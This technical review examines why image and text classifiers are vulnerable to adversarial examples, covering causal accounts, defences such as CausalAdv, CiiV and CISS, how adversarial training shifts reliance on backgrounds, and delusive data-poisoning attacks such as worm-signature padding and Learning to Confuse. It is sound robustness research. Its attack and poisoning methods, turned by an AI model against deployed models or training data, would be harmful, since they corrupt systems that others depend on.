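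$$\min_{x'}\ L(f,x',y_{\text{wrong}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y_{\text{right}})$$

With changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, the new attack fooled its target in 98.6% of cases, about as often as the usual attack (99.6%). But only 0.8% of the new examples also fooled a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% of the usual ones. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new perturbations, the classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary test images because it had learned from the visible shapes, as a person would, and so labeled cats as dogs.

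Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint patterns to exploit. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are near −1 or +1, so a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting caused the vulnerability.

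Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that the problem will persist as long as useful, non-robust features exist, even if flaws such as overfitting are fixed. As Nakkiran says, the two positions are compatible, because the usual attack finds features but other attacks can find errors unrelated to the data's real patterns.

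He also criticises the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on every natural image but gives the opposite value on slightly altered images that never occur in nature. That function meets the definition, so every dataset has such features. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a weakness in the data from a weakness in the functions a network learns.

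Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples exploit superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 50 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.2, the dog feature rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although each contributes only 0.02.

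Those 50 features only need to share space with the dog feature. They don't have to correlate with dogs in the training data, so an attack of this kind would not exploit a spurious correlation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that their theory is still compatible with the mislabelled-image result, because the perturbations would contain combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether overlap between features causes adversarial examples, using small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units. More overlap generally made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Indirect measurements suggested that adversarial training also reduces overlap in ResNet-18, a standard image network, but nobody can yet adjust the overlap in such a network to test whether its robustness changes. Gorton and Lewis say that overlap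 is probably one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one, and that the field has no widely accepted explanation.

### A faint pattern can belong to the class

Suppose that an attack does reverse a faint, predictive pattern. Whether the pattern is a background feature is a separate matter, because size and origin vary independently:

| | A small perturbation can't reverse it | A small perturbation can reverse it |
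| --- | --- | --- |
| **Belongs to the cow** | Outline of the body | Fine texture of the coat |
| **Accompanies the cow** | Grass | Sensor noise of the camera that took most of the cow pictures |

The mislabelled-image experiment doesn't distinguish coat texture from camera noise, because its test images come from the same source as the training images and both patterns would predict the label there. Testing on photographs taken with other cameras would separate the two, since only the coat texture should still predict cows.

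Every non-robust feature is spurious in the broad sense that some change of circumstances, namely an attack, reverses its correlation with the label. One of the *Distill* comments takes this view, treating non-robust features as a special case of superficial correlations, according to the summary by Engstrom and colleagues. By that standard, though, even coat texture is spurious, and calling a feature spurious adds little to the observation that attackers can change it. The causal accounts make the stronger claim that the patterns have no causal connection to the label.

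### Style as a second cause of the image

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, divide the causes of an image X into content C, which also determines the label Y, and style S, which doesn't. This gives the graph

$$S\rightarrow X\leftarrow C\rightarrow Y$$

The attacker adds a perturbation that depends on the image, the label and the network's parameters. Setting the perturbation to zero gives the ordinary distribution, and letting the attacker choose it gives the adversarial distribution, so an attack is an intervention on the causal graph.

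The image is a collider, so style and content become correlated once it is given. To locate the effect of an attack, Zhang and colleagues split the probability of the label by style:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid X)\,P(Y\mid X,s)$$

They write the same sum for attacked images. They argue that an imperceptible perturbation hardly changes the style, so $P(s\mid X)$ stays about the same and the difference must lie in $P(Y\mid X,s)$, the association between label and style for a given image. They conclude that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they rely too heavily on this association.

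The formula alone doesn't justify blaming style, because one can split a probability by any variable in the same way. If an imperceptible perturbation leaves the style unchanged, it presumably leaves the content unchanged too, so one could blame content by the same reasoning.

The graph also does not fit the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite as consistent with their view. In the graph, style is independent of the label until one conditions on the image, so style alone cannot predict the label. But the faint patterns in the experiment do predict the label on their own, since the visible features pointed to the wrong class. If the graph is right, any image feature that correlates with the label does so through content, the only open path, so useful non-robust features must carry information about content. For them to be style features, the graph would need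 another link between style and label, such as a common cause.

The association that the graph does produce is often legitimate. Suppose a cow's coat is equally likely to be light or dark, and the weather is equally likely to be sunny or dull, independently of the coat. In a photograph of medium brightness, however, sunny weather means that the coat must be dark, so a program judging the coat's colour should take the weather into account.

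The defence compares the association on clean and attacked images and tries to make it the same on both:

$$\min_\theta\ d\big(P(Y\mid X),P_\theta(Y\mid\tilde X)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\,d\big(P(Y\mid X,s),P_\theta(Y\mid\tilde X,s)\big)$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the attacked image, $d$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the style term. Style is not observed directly, so the method estimates it from the part of the network's internal representation that is independent of the part used for the main prediction. A second classifier then learns to predict the label from this estimate on both clean and attacked images. This makes the style estimate predict the label consistently, rather than teaching the network to ignore style.

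Without the style term, the practical version reduces to either ordinary adversarial training or TRADES, a popular variant, depending on the settings, so the experiments can show what the term adds. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack results are for a larger network than the one used in the other two columns.

| Training | Clean images | 20-step attack | AutoAttack, larger network |
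| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| The same with the style term | 80.4% | 54.4% | 51.6% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| The same with the style term | 81.2% | 54.6% | 54.1% |

The style term adds about 1 to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy under attack, so adversarial training provides most of the robustness. The style term also reduces overfitting that makes the classifier less robust late in training. By the last round, accuracy under the 20-step attack had fallen to 46.4% with adversarial training alone and to 51.8% with the style term.

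Researchers regard adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as the serious test of a defence. Zhang and colleagues added their own training objective to the attack, which lowered accuracy only from 51.8% to 51.7%. Running the ordinary attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 48.1%.

### A hidden common cause

*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) uses a different graph, X ← C → Y, together with the legitimate arrow X → Y, where C is a confounding pattern. In its example, images of the handwritten digit 1 contain many vertical edges. A network can learn to count these edges instead of recognising the digit, and an attacker can add a few edges more easily than redraw the digit.

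This graph fits the mislabelled-image experiment because the confounder makes the pattern alone predictive of the label. A graph in which the class causes the pattern, as it causes coat texture, would fit equally well.

Tang and colleagues define the confounding effect as the difference between what the image predicts and what it causes, $P(Y\mid X)-P(Y\mid do(X))$. For a wrong answer $\hat y$, they then describe an attack as

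$$\max_\delta\ \Big[P(\hat y\mid X=x+\delta)-P(\hat y\mid do(X=x+\delta))\Big]$$

on the condition that the perturbation leaves the causal effect unchanged:

$$P(\hat y\mid do(X=x+\delta))=P(\hat y\mid do(X=x))$$

They justify the condition by the definition of an adversarial example, which must not change what the picture shows. But the condition makes the second term in the brackets a constant, so maximising the difference is the same as maximising the first term, which every attack of this kind already does. Under the formula, any successful attack counts as exploiting a confounder, whatever caused it to succeed. The formula would even apply to Nakkiran's black and white images, where the cause was overfitting.

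The notation also implicitly assumes that the network's estimate of $P(\hat y\mid X)$ matches the true probability, which describes how labels and images occur together in the world. An attacker raises the network's estimate, which can differ widely from the true probability on perturbed images because the network never saw them in training. Some of the difference may be error that no correlation in the data explains.

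Tang and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a dataset of triangles, squares and circles scattered with small coloured blocks. Each block in a triangle picture has an 80% chance of being blue and a 10% chance each of being green or red. Green is the most common colour in square pictures, and red is the most common in circle pictures. Attacks on a standard network mostly recoloured the blocks and left the shapes almost intact, whereas attacks on a network with the team's defence distorted the shapes.

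The dataset shows that attackers can exploit a false cue if the network relies on one. It gives little evidence about imperceptible attacks, because the team planted the cue and let the attack change each pixel by up to 128/255. That is half the full brightness range and 16 times the limit in their tests on photographs.

### Instrumental variables

If the confounder is invisible, nobody can average over its values, so backdoor adjustment is impossible. An instrumental variable offers another way to isolate a causal effect. It is a variable R that influences X, is independent of the confounder, and affects Y only through X. Tang and colleagues explain it with a linear model. In numbers, let

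$$x=c+r,\qquad y=2x+3c$$

where $c$ is a hidden confounder with average 0 and variance 1, and $r$ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. Raising $x$ by 1 raises $y$ by 2. A straight line fitted to many pairs of $x$ and $y$ has a slope of 3.5, because a high $x$ often comes with a high $c$, which raises $y$ as well. Now compare the two outcomes of the coin toss. The average of $x$ is +1 after one and −1 after the other, a difference of 2. The average of $y$ differs by 4, since $c$ averages 0 in both groups. Dividing 4 by 2 gives the true effect without any measurement of $c$.

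For images, Tang and colleagues use masks as the instrument. Each mask keeps most pixels near a chosen centre and fewer towards the edges, roughly as the retina does, and the centre can be in nine places. Their method, CiiV, assumes that evidence from causal features grows in proportion to the share $\alpha$ of the picture that a mask leaves visible, while the confounding pattern contributes a fixed amount $k$. If the whole picture provides causal evidence $D$, the network's output under mask $i$ is $\alpha_iD+k$. Training penalises the difference

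$$\big|\alpha_j(\alpha_iD+k)-\alpha_i(\alpha_jD+k)\big|=|\alpha_j-\alpha_i|\,|k|$$

The causal evidence cancels out, so the network can lower the penalty only by reducing $k$.

The masks are independent of any confounder, as an instrument requires. The other assumption is harder to defend, because a mask hides part of a faint pattern just as it hides part of a cow. Tang and colleagues assume that the faint patterns are local and collapse under different masks, whereas causal features are large structures that change steadily. They acknowledge that this restricts the method to fragile patterns. It isn't meant to remove a visible confounder such as the keyboard that usually appears with a monitor.

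The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. One version of AutoAttack limits the change to each pixel, and the other limits the overall size of the perturbation.

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack, limit per pixel | AutoAttack, overall limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| CiiV | 86.9% | 43.2% | 82.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 54.2% | 79.0% |

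CiiV matched adversarial training under the per-pixel limit without using adversarial examples, and did much better under the overall limit. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 100 classes, it did worse than adversarial training under the per-pixel limit (8.7% against 13.5%).

The masks seem to matter more than the causal penalty. On CIFAR-100, the standard network's accuracy under the per-pixel AutoAttack was 0%. Masks alone raised it to 18.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 23.1%. Tang and colleagues regard masking as an approximation of the same intervention, but it may also help by disrupting small perturbations.

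Tang and colleagues note that many defences looked strong until someone tested them properly. They therefore followed a published checklist, which included attacks that need no gradients and attacks with unlimited budgets, and their defence, CiiV, behaved as the checklist requires. But CiiV's masks and exposure levels include random noise, so the direction of the loss gradient changes from one run to the next. An attacker can counter this by averaging over many runs, and the paper doesn't mention such an attack. When the team averaged over one random exposure instead of three, accuracy under the per-pixel AutoAttack rose from 43.2% to 57.3%. Either the extra noise destroys more of the confounding patterns, as the team believes, or it makes the attack less effective.

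### Jargon in film reviews

Attacks on text replace words or rewrite sentences while keeping the meaning. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, apply the confounder graph X ← N → Y to these attacks, where N is the confounder. Professional critics use more jargon than other reviewers and also give harsher verdicts, so jargon predicts a negative review. Adding jargon to a favourable review might then fool a classifier.

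Zhao and colleagues start from backdoor adjustment, which here averages $p(y\mid x,n)$ over the distribution $p(n)$. They let $n$ be normally distributed noise and replace $p(y\mid x,n)$ with a network's output for $x+n$. The calculation then amounts to randomised smoothing, an existing defence that adds noise to many copies of an input and averages the outputs.

Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the averaged output is $p_A$ for the leading class and $p_B$ for the runner-up, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than

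$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this radius is 1.28.

One can't add such noise to words directly, so the team's method, CISS, first uses an encoder to convert the text into a list of numbers. The encoder also gives an upper limit on how far word substitutions can move those numbers. If the limit is below $R$, no combination of substitutions from a fixed list of similar words can change the classifier's prediction. Training lowers the limit and increases $R$ at the same time.

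CISS classified 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB film reviews correctly with this guarantee. The best earlier methods reached 83.8% and 69.2%. A word-substitution attack cut the accuracy of undefended BERT, a widely used language model, from over 92% to 5.7% on the film reviews.

Unlike a test against known attacks, the guarantee covers any attack that uses only the listed substitutions, including attacks not yet invented. It doesn't cover rewritten sentences. When Zhao and colleagues combined substitutions with changes in sentence structure that the model had not been trained on, accuracy was between 74% and 83%, still about seven points above the alternatives.

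The guarantee holds whether or not the causal explanation is true, because its proof uses only the properties of the noise. Replacing the confounder with noise is an analogy. In backdoor adjustment, $n$ would be the actual amount of jargon and $p(n)$ its distribution among reviews, but CISS measures neither. It adds the same kind of noise whatever the confounder is, so its success is evidence that smoothing works, not that the causal graph is correct.

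### Causal defences of 2025 and 2026

None of the three teams learned its graph from data. Zhang and colleagues say they relied on outside knowledge because inferring a precise graph from images was beyond the scope of their work. The choice of graph matters because theirs makes style independent of content, while the confounder graph assumes a link between the false pattern and the label.

More recent work still combines causal ideas with adversarial training. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) adapts attack methods to explain a classifier's decisions. It lists several defences that draw on causality but still describes adversarial training as highly effective.

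*Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) observes that networks rely on non-causal shortcuts, and criticises adversarial training as a brute-force remedy that gives no insight into why it works. Its method adds attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the input influences the answer, to adversarial training. It also derives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the answer. Bounds of this kind depend on the network's sensitivity. If the correct class leads by 2 points and a perturbation of size 1 can reduce the lead by at most 4, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 0.5. Halving the sensitivity doubles that minimum. The calculation does not distinguish sensitivity to spurious features, such as grass or camera noise, from sensitivity to the cow's own coat.

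If adversarial examples and background failures had the same cause, a remedy for one should help with the other. Wang and colleagues, however, build on an earlier finding that adversarial training can make a classifier less robust to distribution shift.

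## What adversarial training does to reliance on backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) reports that adversarial training made classifiers rely more on backgrounds, both in a linear model and in most of the tests on photographs. If adversarial vulnerability came only from spurious correlations, one would expect adversarial training to reduce that reliance.

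### The attacker's budget as a penalty on weights

Moayeri and colleagues begin with regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class:

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^*\rangle+W$$

The features $X$ follow a normal distribution, $W$ is independent noise, and the true weights $\theta^*$ are zero for every background feature. The background features correlate with the causal ones but add no information once those are known, so standard training on plenty of data gives the background features no weight.

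An attacker may now add a perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. The size is the sum of the absolute changes to all features under an ℓ1 budget, the square root of the sum of the squared changes under an ℓ2 budget, and the largest absolute change to any one feature under an ℓ∞ budget.

The perturbation moves the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$, and the most the attacker can achieve is $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. For an ℓ1 budget, $\|\theta\|_q$ is the largest weight, ignoring signs. For ℓ2 it is the length of the weight vector, and for ℓ∞ the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker always pushes in the direction that increases the existing error. Averaging the squared error over the data then gives

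$$L(\theta)=\sigma_\theta^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the model's error without an attack. Standard training minimises only the first term. The other two penalise large weights, and the attacker's budget determines what counts as large.

### Splitting the weight

Take a causal feature and a background feature that are always equal, each with variance 1, and an outcome that equals both, with no noise. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict the outcome perfectly, so $\sigma_\theta$ is 0 and only $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$ remains:

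| Budget | All weight on one feature | Half on each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | ε² | ε²/4 |
| ℓ2 | ε² | ε²/2 |
| ℓ∞ | ε² | ε² |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 constraint, an attacker who changes both features must change each by less than $\varepsilon$, but under ℓ∞ the attacker can change both by the full $\varepsilon$, so the classifier gains nothing by splitting its weight between them.

With perfect correlation, using the background adds no error on clean data. If the correlation is 0.9, weight on the background does add error, so standard training uses only the causal feature. But under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, moving a fifth of the weight to the background lowers the adversarial loss from 0.25 to about 0.237, while raising the ordinary squared error from 0 to 0.008. Adversarial training therefore uses the background despite the slightly higher error on clean data, because the attacker then has to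 deal with a second feature.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general result. If a linear model has more parameters than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Adversarial training finds the set with the smallest norm, as long as the perturbation budget is below a threshold. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that ℓ∞ training gives sparse solutions, much like the lasso, a method that sets many weights to zero. ℓ2 training resembles ridge regression, which tends to spread weight across correlated features.

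### Why scale matters under ℓ∞

If the background feature is three times as large as the causal one, a weight of 1/3 is enough to predict the outcome. An ℓ∞ attacker can still change the feature by only ε, which moves the prediction by ε/3. Using the background alone gives a loss of ε²/9, compared with ε² for the causal feature alone, and the best model ignores the causal feature. If the background feature is a third as large as the causal one, it needs a weight of 3. Using it alone then gives a loss of 9ε², so the best model ignores the background. Under ℓ2, the best model still uses both features. The background supplies 90% of the prediction when it is three times as large as the causal feature, and 10% when it is a third as large.

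In a photograph, scale is roughly how much the pixel values must change before the classifier treats one background as another. A small ℓ∞ budget may be enough to make two dog breeds hard to distinguish, but not to make a meadow look like a lake.

Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for a model with two causal and three background features. As the perturbation budget grew, the background features accounted for a larger share of the squared weights under ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, this happened only after the team had scaled up the background features. The team then broke the correlations by adding random noise to how the background features were generated. This consistently harmed models trained on all the features more than models restricted to the causal ones.

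The theory assumes unlimited data and features that occupy separate parts of the input. Grass and a cow roughly satisfy the second condition, but a colour cast over the whole picture does not.

### Twenty networks

To see whether real networks behave in the same way, Moayeri and colleagues took 20 adversarially trained networks, all trained on ImageNet. Half were ResNet-18s and half ResNet-50s, with five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255) for each design. The team compared them with standard networks of the same design on five benchmarks:

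| Benchmark | Comparison | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-9 | Backgrounds from the same class or a random one | Larger gap in 9 of 10 networks | Larger gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Matching or mismatched backgrounds | Larger gap in 10 of 10 | Larger gap in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or the background | Relatively less sensitive to the object | Relatively less sensitive to the object |
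| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on causal or other regions | Relatively less sensitive to causal regions | No such decrease |
| ObjectNet | ImageNet photographs or objects photographed in people's homes | Larger relative loss | Larger relative loss |

Switching ImageNet-9 objects from same-class to random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9% for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with the largest ℓ2 budget and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. For Waterbirds, each network's features were kept fixed and only a new last layer was trained.

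Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate in general. That same ResNet-50 scored 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 75.8% for the standard one. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues included a control, ImageNet-C, whose images have blur, noise and similar damage that affects object and background alike. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy was roughly the same in all the networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower after adversarial training, so the general loss of accuracy does not fully explain the ObjectNet result. However, ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, which changes their visible shape, so it is weaker evidence about backgrounds than ImageNet-9 or Waterbirds.

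The evidence for an effect is strong for ℓ2 training. Five further network designs, each with an ℓ2 budget of 3, gave similar results. For ℓ∞ training, the gaps were larger in 5 or 6 networks out of 10, which is about what one would expect if the training made no difference, although the gaps tended to grow with the budget. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that scale explains the difference between RIVAL10, which has ten classes with very different backgrounds, and Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand classes. With so many classes, a small change to a background may be enough to make it indicate a different class. They did not measure the scale directly.

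### A false cue that makes attacks harder

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the causal claim by adding a spurious correlation and measuring whether the classifier became easier to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five, by raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained ResNet-18s on these images in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same link between tint and class.

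The stronger the correlation, the more images the networks classified correctly under attack. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on clean images. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect, as did natural backgrounds. Networks fine-tuned and attacked on ImageNet-9 objects with same-class backgrounds did better than those fine-tuned and attacked on objects with random backgrounds.

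The tint is spurious but hard to reverse, because a shift of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 per pixel that attackers on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed. It is a robust feature in the sense used by Ilyas and colleagues. The protection depends on the attacker's limits, since someone who could repaint the picture would only have to swap the tints. It also depends on the correlation still holding in the test images.

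### When perturbations reduce reliance on the background

In the regression model, standard training puts no weight on the background, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on it. When a classifier has imperfect information about the object, as in the earlier Gaussian model of shape and scenery, it already uses the background, and adversarial training can either increase or reduce that reliance. Wang and colleagues analyse this case.

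Adversarial training computes new perturbations at every step, which makes it hard to analyse, so they replace it with two stages. First they fit a linear classifier to clean data and use it to compute one perturbation for each training example. Then they fit a second classifier to the perturbed examples and test it on clean data in which background and label are independent. They report results for a budget of 0.01:

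- With a moderate correlation between background and label, ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced test data over a wide range of separabilities.
- With a strong correlation, ℓ∞ perturbations still help if shape is easier to separate than scenery, but can hurt if scenery is easier.
- ℓ2 perturbations generally bring no such improvement. A few gains appeared in the experiments, but in no consistent pattern, and Wang and colleagues attribute them to noise.

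A rough calculation with a larger shift shows why the conditions matter. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and an ℓ∞ attacker shifts both by 0.1 towards the wrong class. The table shows how far each measurement favours the correct label on average, before and after the shift. In the first row, the background measurement averages +1 on the 60% of pictures that match and −1 on the other 40%, so its overall average before the shift is 0.2.

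| Training data | Shape | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% match, both equally clear | 1 → 0.9 (−10%) | 0.2 → 0.1 (−50%) |
| 95% match, background clearer | 1 → 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 → 1.7 (−6%) |
| 95% match, shape clearer | 2 → 1.9 (−5%) | 0.9 → 0.8 (−11%) |

An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every measurement by the same amount, which does more damage to the weaker cue. An ℓ2 attacker shifts each measurement in proportion to the weight the classifier gives it, so the attack changes a background little if the classifier hardly uses it.

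In the first row, the best classifier for clean data gives the background 0.10 times as much weight as shape. After the shift, the ratio is about 0.06. The benefit is small because the original classifier relied little on the background. It gets 83.9% of balanced test pictures right, and one that used shape alone would get 84.1%.

Wang and colleagues compared their two-stage method with ordinary adversarial training and found the same pattern, but only with linear classifiers on artificial data with two measurements. They do not define a "moderate" correlation numerically. Their result may still explain a finding from the earlier study by Moayeri and colleagues. When that study's tests were extended to a wider version of ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training seemed in some cases to reduce reliance on the background, which Moayeri and colleagues' own theory does not explain. Confirming the connection would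 require measuring how separable object and background are in real photographs, which Wang and colleagues describe as difficult.

### Training towards more confident answers

Some versions of adversarial training also use inverse adversarial examples. These are images altered slightly to lower the loss, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the correct label. Training then pushes the network's output on the attacked image towards its output on the inverse example.

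Luo, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that much of this confidence comes from the background. They used attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the answer, and measured how much the highlighted area overlapped with the background. As the inverse perturbations grew stronger, the overlap rose more in a network trained with inverse examples than in one given ordinary adversarial training.

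The measurement builds on *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024), which defines the background as the regions with low activation in an attention map, not as everything outside the object's outline. A rising overlap therefore shows only that attention spreads to regions that normally receive little of it, which could include parts of the object, such as a cow's legs. The measurement also compares two kinds of adversarial training, so it does not show whether either makes a network rely on backgrounds more than standard training does.

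Zhang and colleagues offer a second measure, the gap between accuracy under attack on training images and on test images. On CIFAR-10 the gap grew from 9.4 to 14.4 points as they tripled the strength of the inverse perturbations. They interpret a larger gap as stronger reliance on spurious correlations, but a link between grass and cows that holds in both sets of images raises accuracy on both and need not create a gap. The gap is better evidence that the network memorised details of its training images.

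Background can also help. Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class and found that accuracy fell considerably for some classes but hardly changed, or even rose, for others. Their method therefore subtracts only part of the background's influence from the scores that serve as the training target:

$$z^*=z-w\,z_B$$

Here $z$ contains the network's scores for the inverse example, $z_B$ contains its scores when only the background is visible, and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1 that a separate network estimates for each image. The 2024 method always used $w=1$. On ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.2% with plain inverse adversarial training, 41.7% with full subtraction and 42.9% with the adaptive version. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 62.6% with plain training to 65.9% with full subtraction and 67.1% with the adaptive version.

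These gains don't establish that the network stopped using false cues. The estimator treats a background as harmful if the network is more confident without the object than with it. If grass alone made the network 80% confident of a cow, and adding the cow raised that to 90%, the grass would count as helpful and the method would leave this reliance in place. Some of the supporting results also need checking. For all four methods that Luo and colleagues compare, the AutoAttack score on SVHN (house numbers) is exactly 19.67 points above the score on CIFAR-10, and the score on MNIST is exactly 40.60 points above it. Separate training runs are very unlikely to produce such a match by chance.

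### Visible backgrounds and faint cues

Supporters of the causal claim can reply that grass is the wrong feature to measure. *CausalAdv* and similar work attribute vulnerability to patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, whereas Moayeri and colleagues mostly test reliance on visible scenery. They concede that the two kinds of spurious feature "may be distinct".

Adversarial training penalises reliance on any cue that a small change to the image can reverse, whatever the cue's origin. It therefore discourages the use of an animal's coat texture as well as camera noise, and can shift weight to the grass behind the animal as well as to the outline of its body. A network could come to rely less on faint spurious patterns but more on scenery.

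The two kinds of cue are not fully separate, though. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes networks trained on perturbed images from datasets with strong background correlations, including Waterbirds. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations focused heavily on the backgrounds. Networks trained on plausible counterfactuals, which are changes that make an image look like a realistic member of another class, focused more on the animals. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with standard training. A perturbation computed from a biased classifier can thus pass on that classifier's reliance on backgrounds to a network trained on it, even if the perturbation is too small to replace the background.

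The results of Moayeri and colleagues count against the broad claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious correlations in general, and that fixing one would therefore fix the other. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that classifiers are vulnerable partly because they use predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, and that some of those patterns may be spurious. The narrower claim does not predict how adversarial training affects reliance on backgrounds such as grass. One could test it by adding a faint pattern, such as artificial camera noise, to the pictures of one class and measuring how much a network relies on that pattern with and without adversarial training.

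## Delusive attacks

In the failures described so far, the false cue was in the training data before any attacker arrived. A delusive attacker puts one there, through small changes to correctly labelled training inputs. With $\delta_i$ for the change to training example $i$ and $\varepsilon$ for the budget, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\hat\theta(\delta);(x,y))\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(\delta)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i}\ell(\theta;(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i))$$

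The right-hand formula describes standard training on the altered examples, and the left-hand formula gives the resulting classifier's loss on clean data. The classifier's parameters depend on the attack, so an attacker can only measure the exact effect of a set of changes by training a classifier on the altered examples. This makes the problem much harder than finding an adversarial example for a trained classifier.

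### Red herrings for worm filters

The name comes from computer security. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied programs that learn to recognise worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves across a network. One of these, the conjunction learner, collects samples of a worm and lists every string of bytes that appears in all of them. It then blocks new traffic only if the traffic contains every string on the list.

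The worm's author controls much of what the worm sends and can pad it with meaningless strings. Newsome and colleagues call an author who does this a delusive adversary. The padded samples are still worms, so their labels are correct. Suppose every copy contains the same 400 meaningless strings. The learner adds all 400 to its list of strings that a worm must contain. The author then leaves one string out, and the filter misses every new copy until the learner has seen one and removed that string from the list. The author then leaves out another string.

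By their calculation, an ordinary shape-changing worm would infect about 5,000 of a million vulnerable computers before the filter stopped it. With the padding, it would infect 330,000, even if every filter update reached all computers instantly.

The same attack had little effect on a naive Bayes learner, which adds up evidence from many strings without requiring any one of them. Newsome and colleagues found a different attack for that learner, in which the worm's author adds strings to it that also occur together in a small share of harmless traffic. The filter must then either block that traffic or let the worm through.

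### Noise for neural networks

In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) applied the idea to deep networks. They trained two networks together. A generator turned each image into a noise pattern within the budget, and an imaginary victim learned to classify the noisy images. They recorded the victim's training steps, then adjusted the generator so that the same steps would hurt the victim's accuracy on clean images more. They repeated this for 500 rounds.

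| Test accuracy after training on | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Two ImageNet classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 99.3% | 77.3% | 88.5% |
| Noisy images | 0.25% | 28.8% | 54.2% |

The perturbation budget for the digits was large, at 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, compared with 0.032 for CIFAR-10. Even so, an accuracy of 0.25% is surprisingly low. A classifier that ignored the digits would get about 10% right, so this one must have used some feature of the digits but associated it with the wrong classes.

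Feng and colleagues also gave the trained classifiers the noise without the images. The classifiers predicted the correct class of the missing image in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset. The noise also lowered the accuracy of other kinds of classifier that the generator had never trained against, including random forests.

### Protecting data from training

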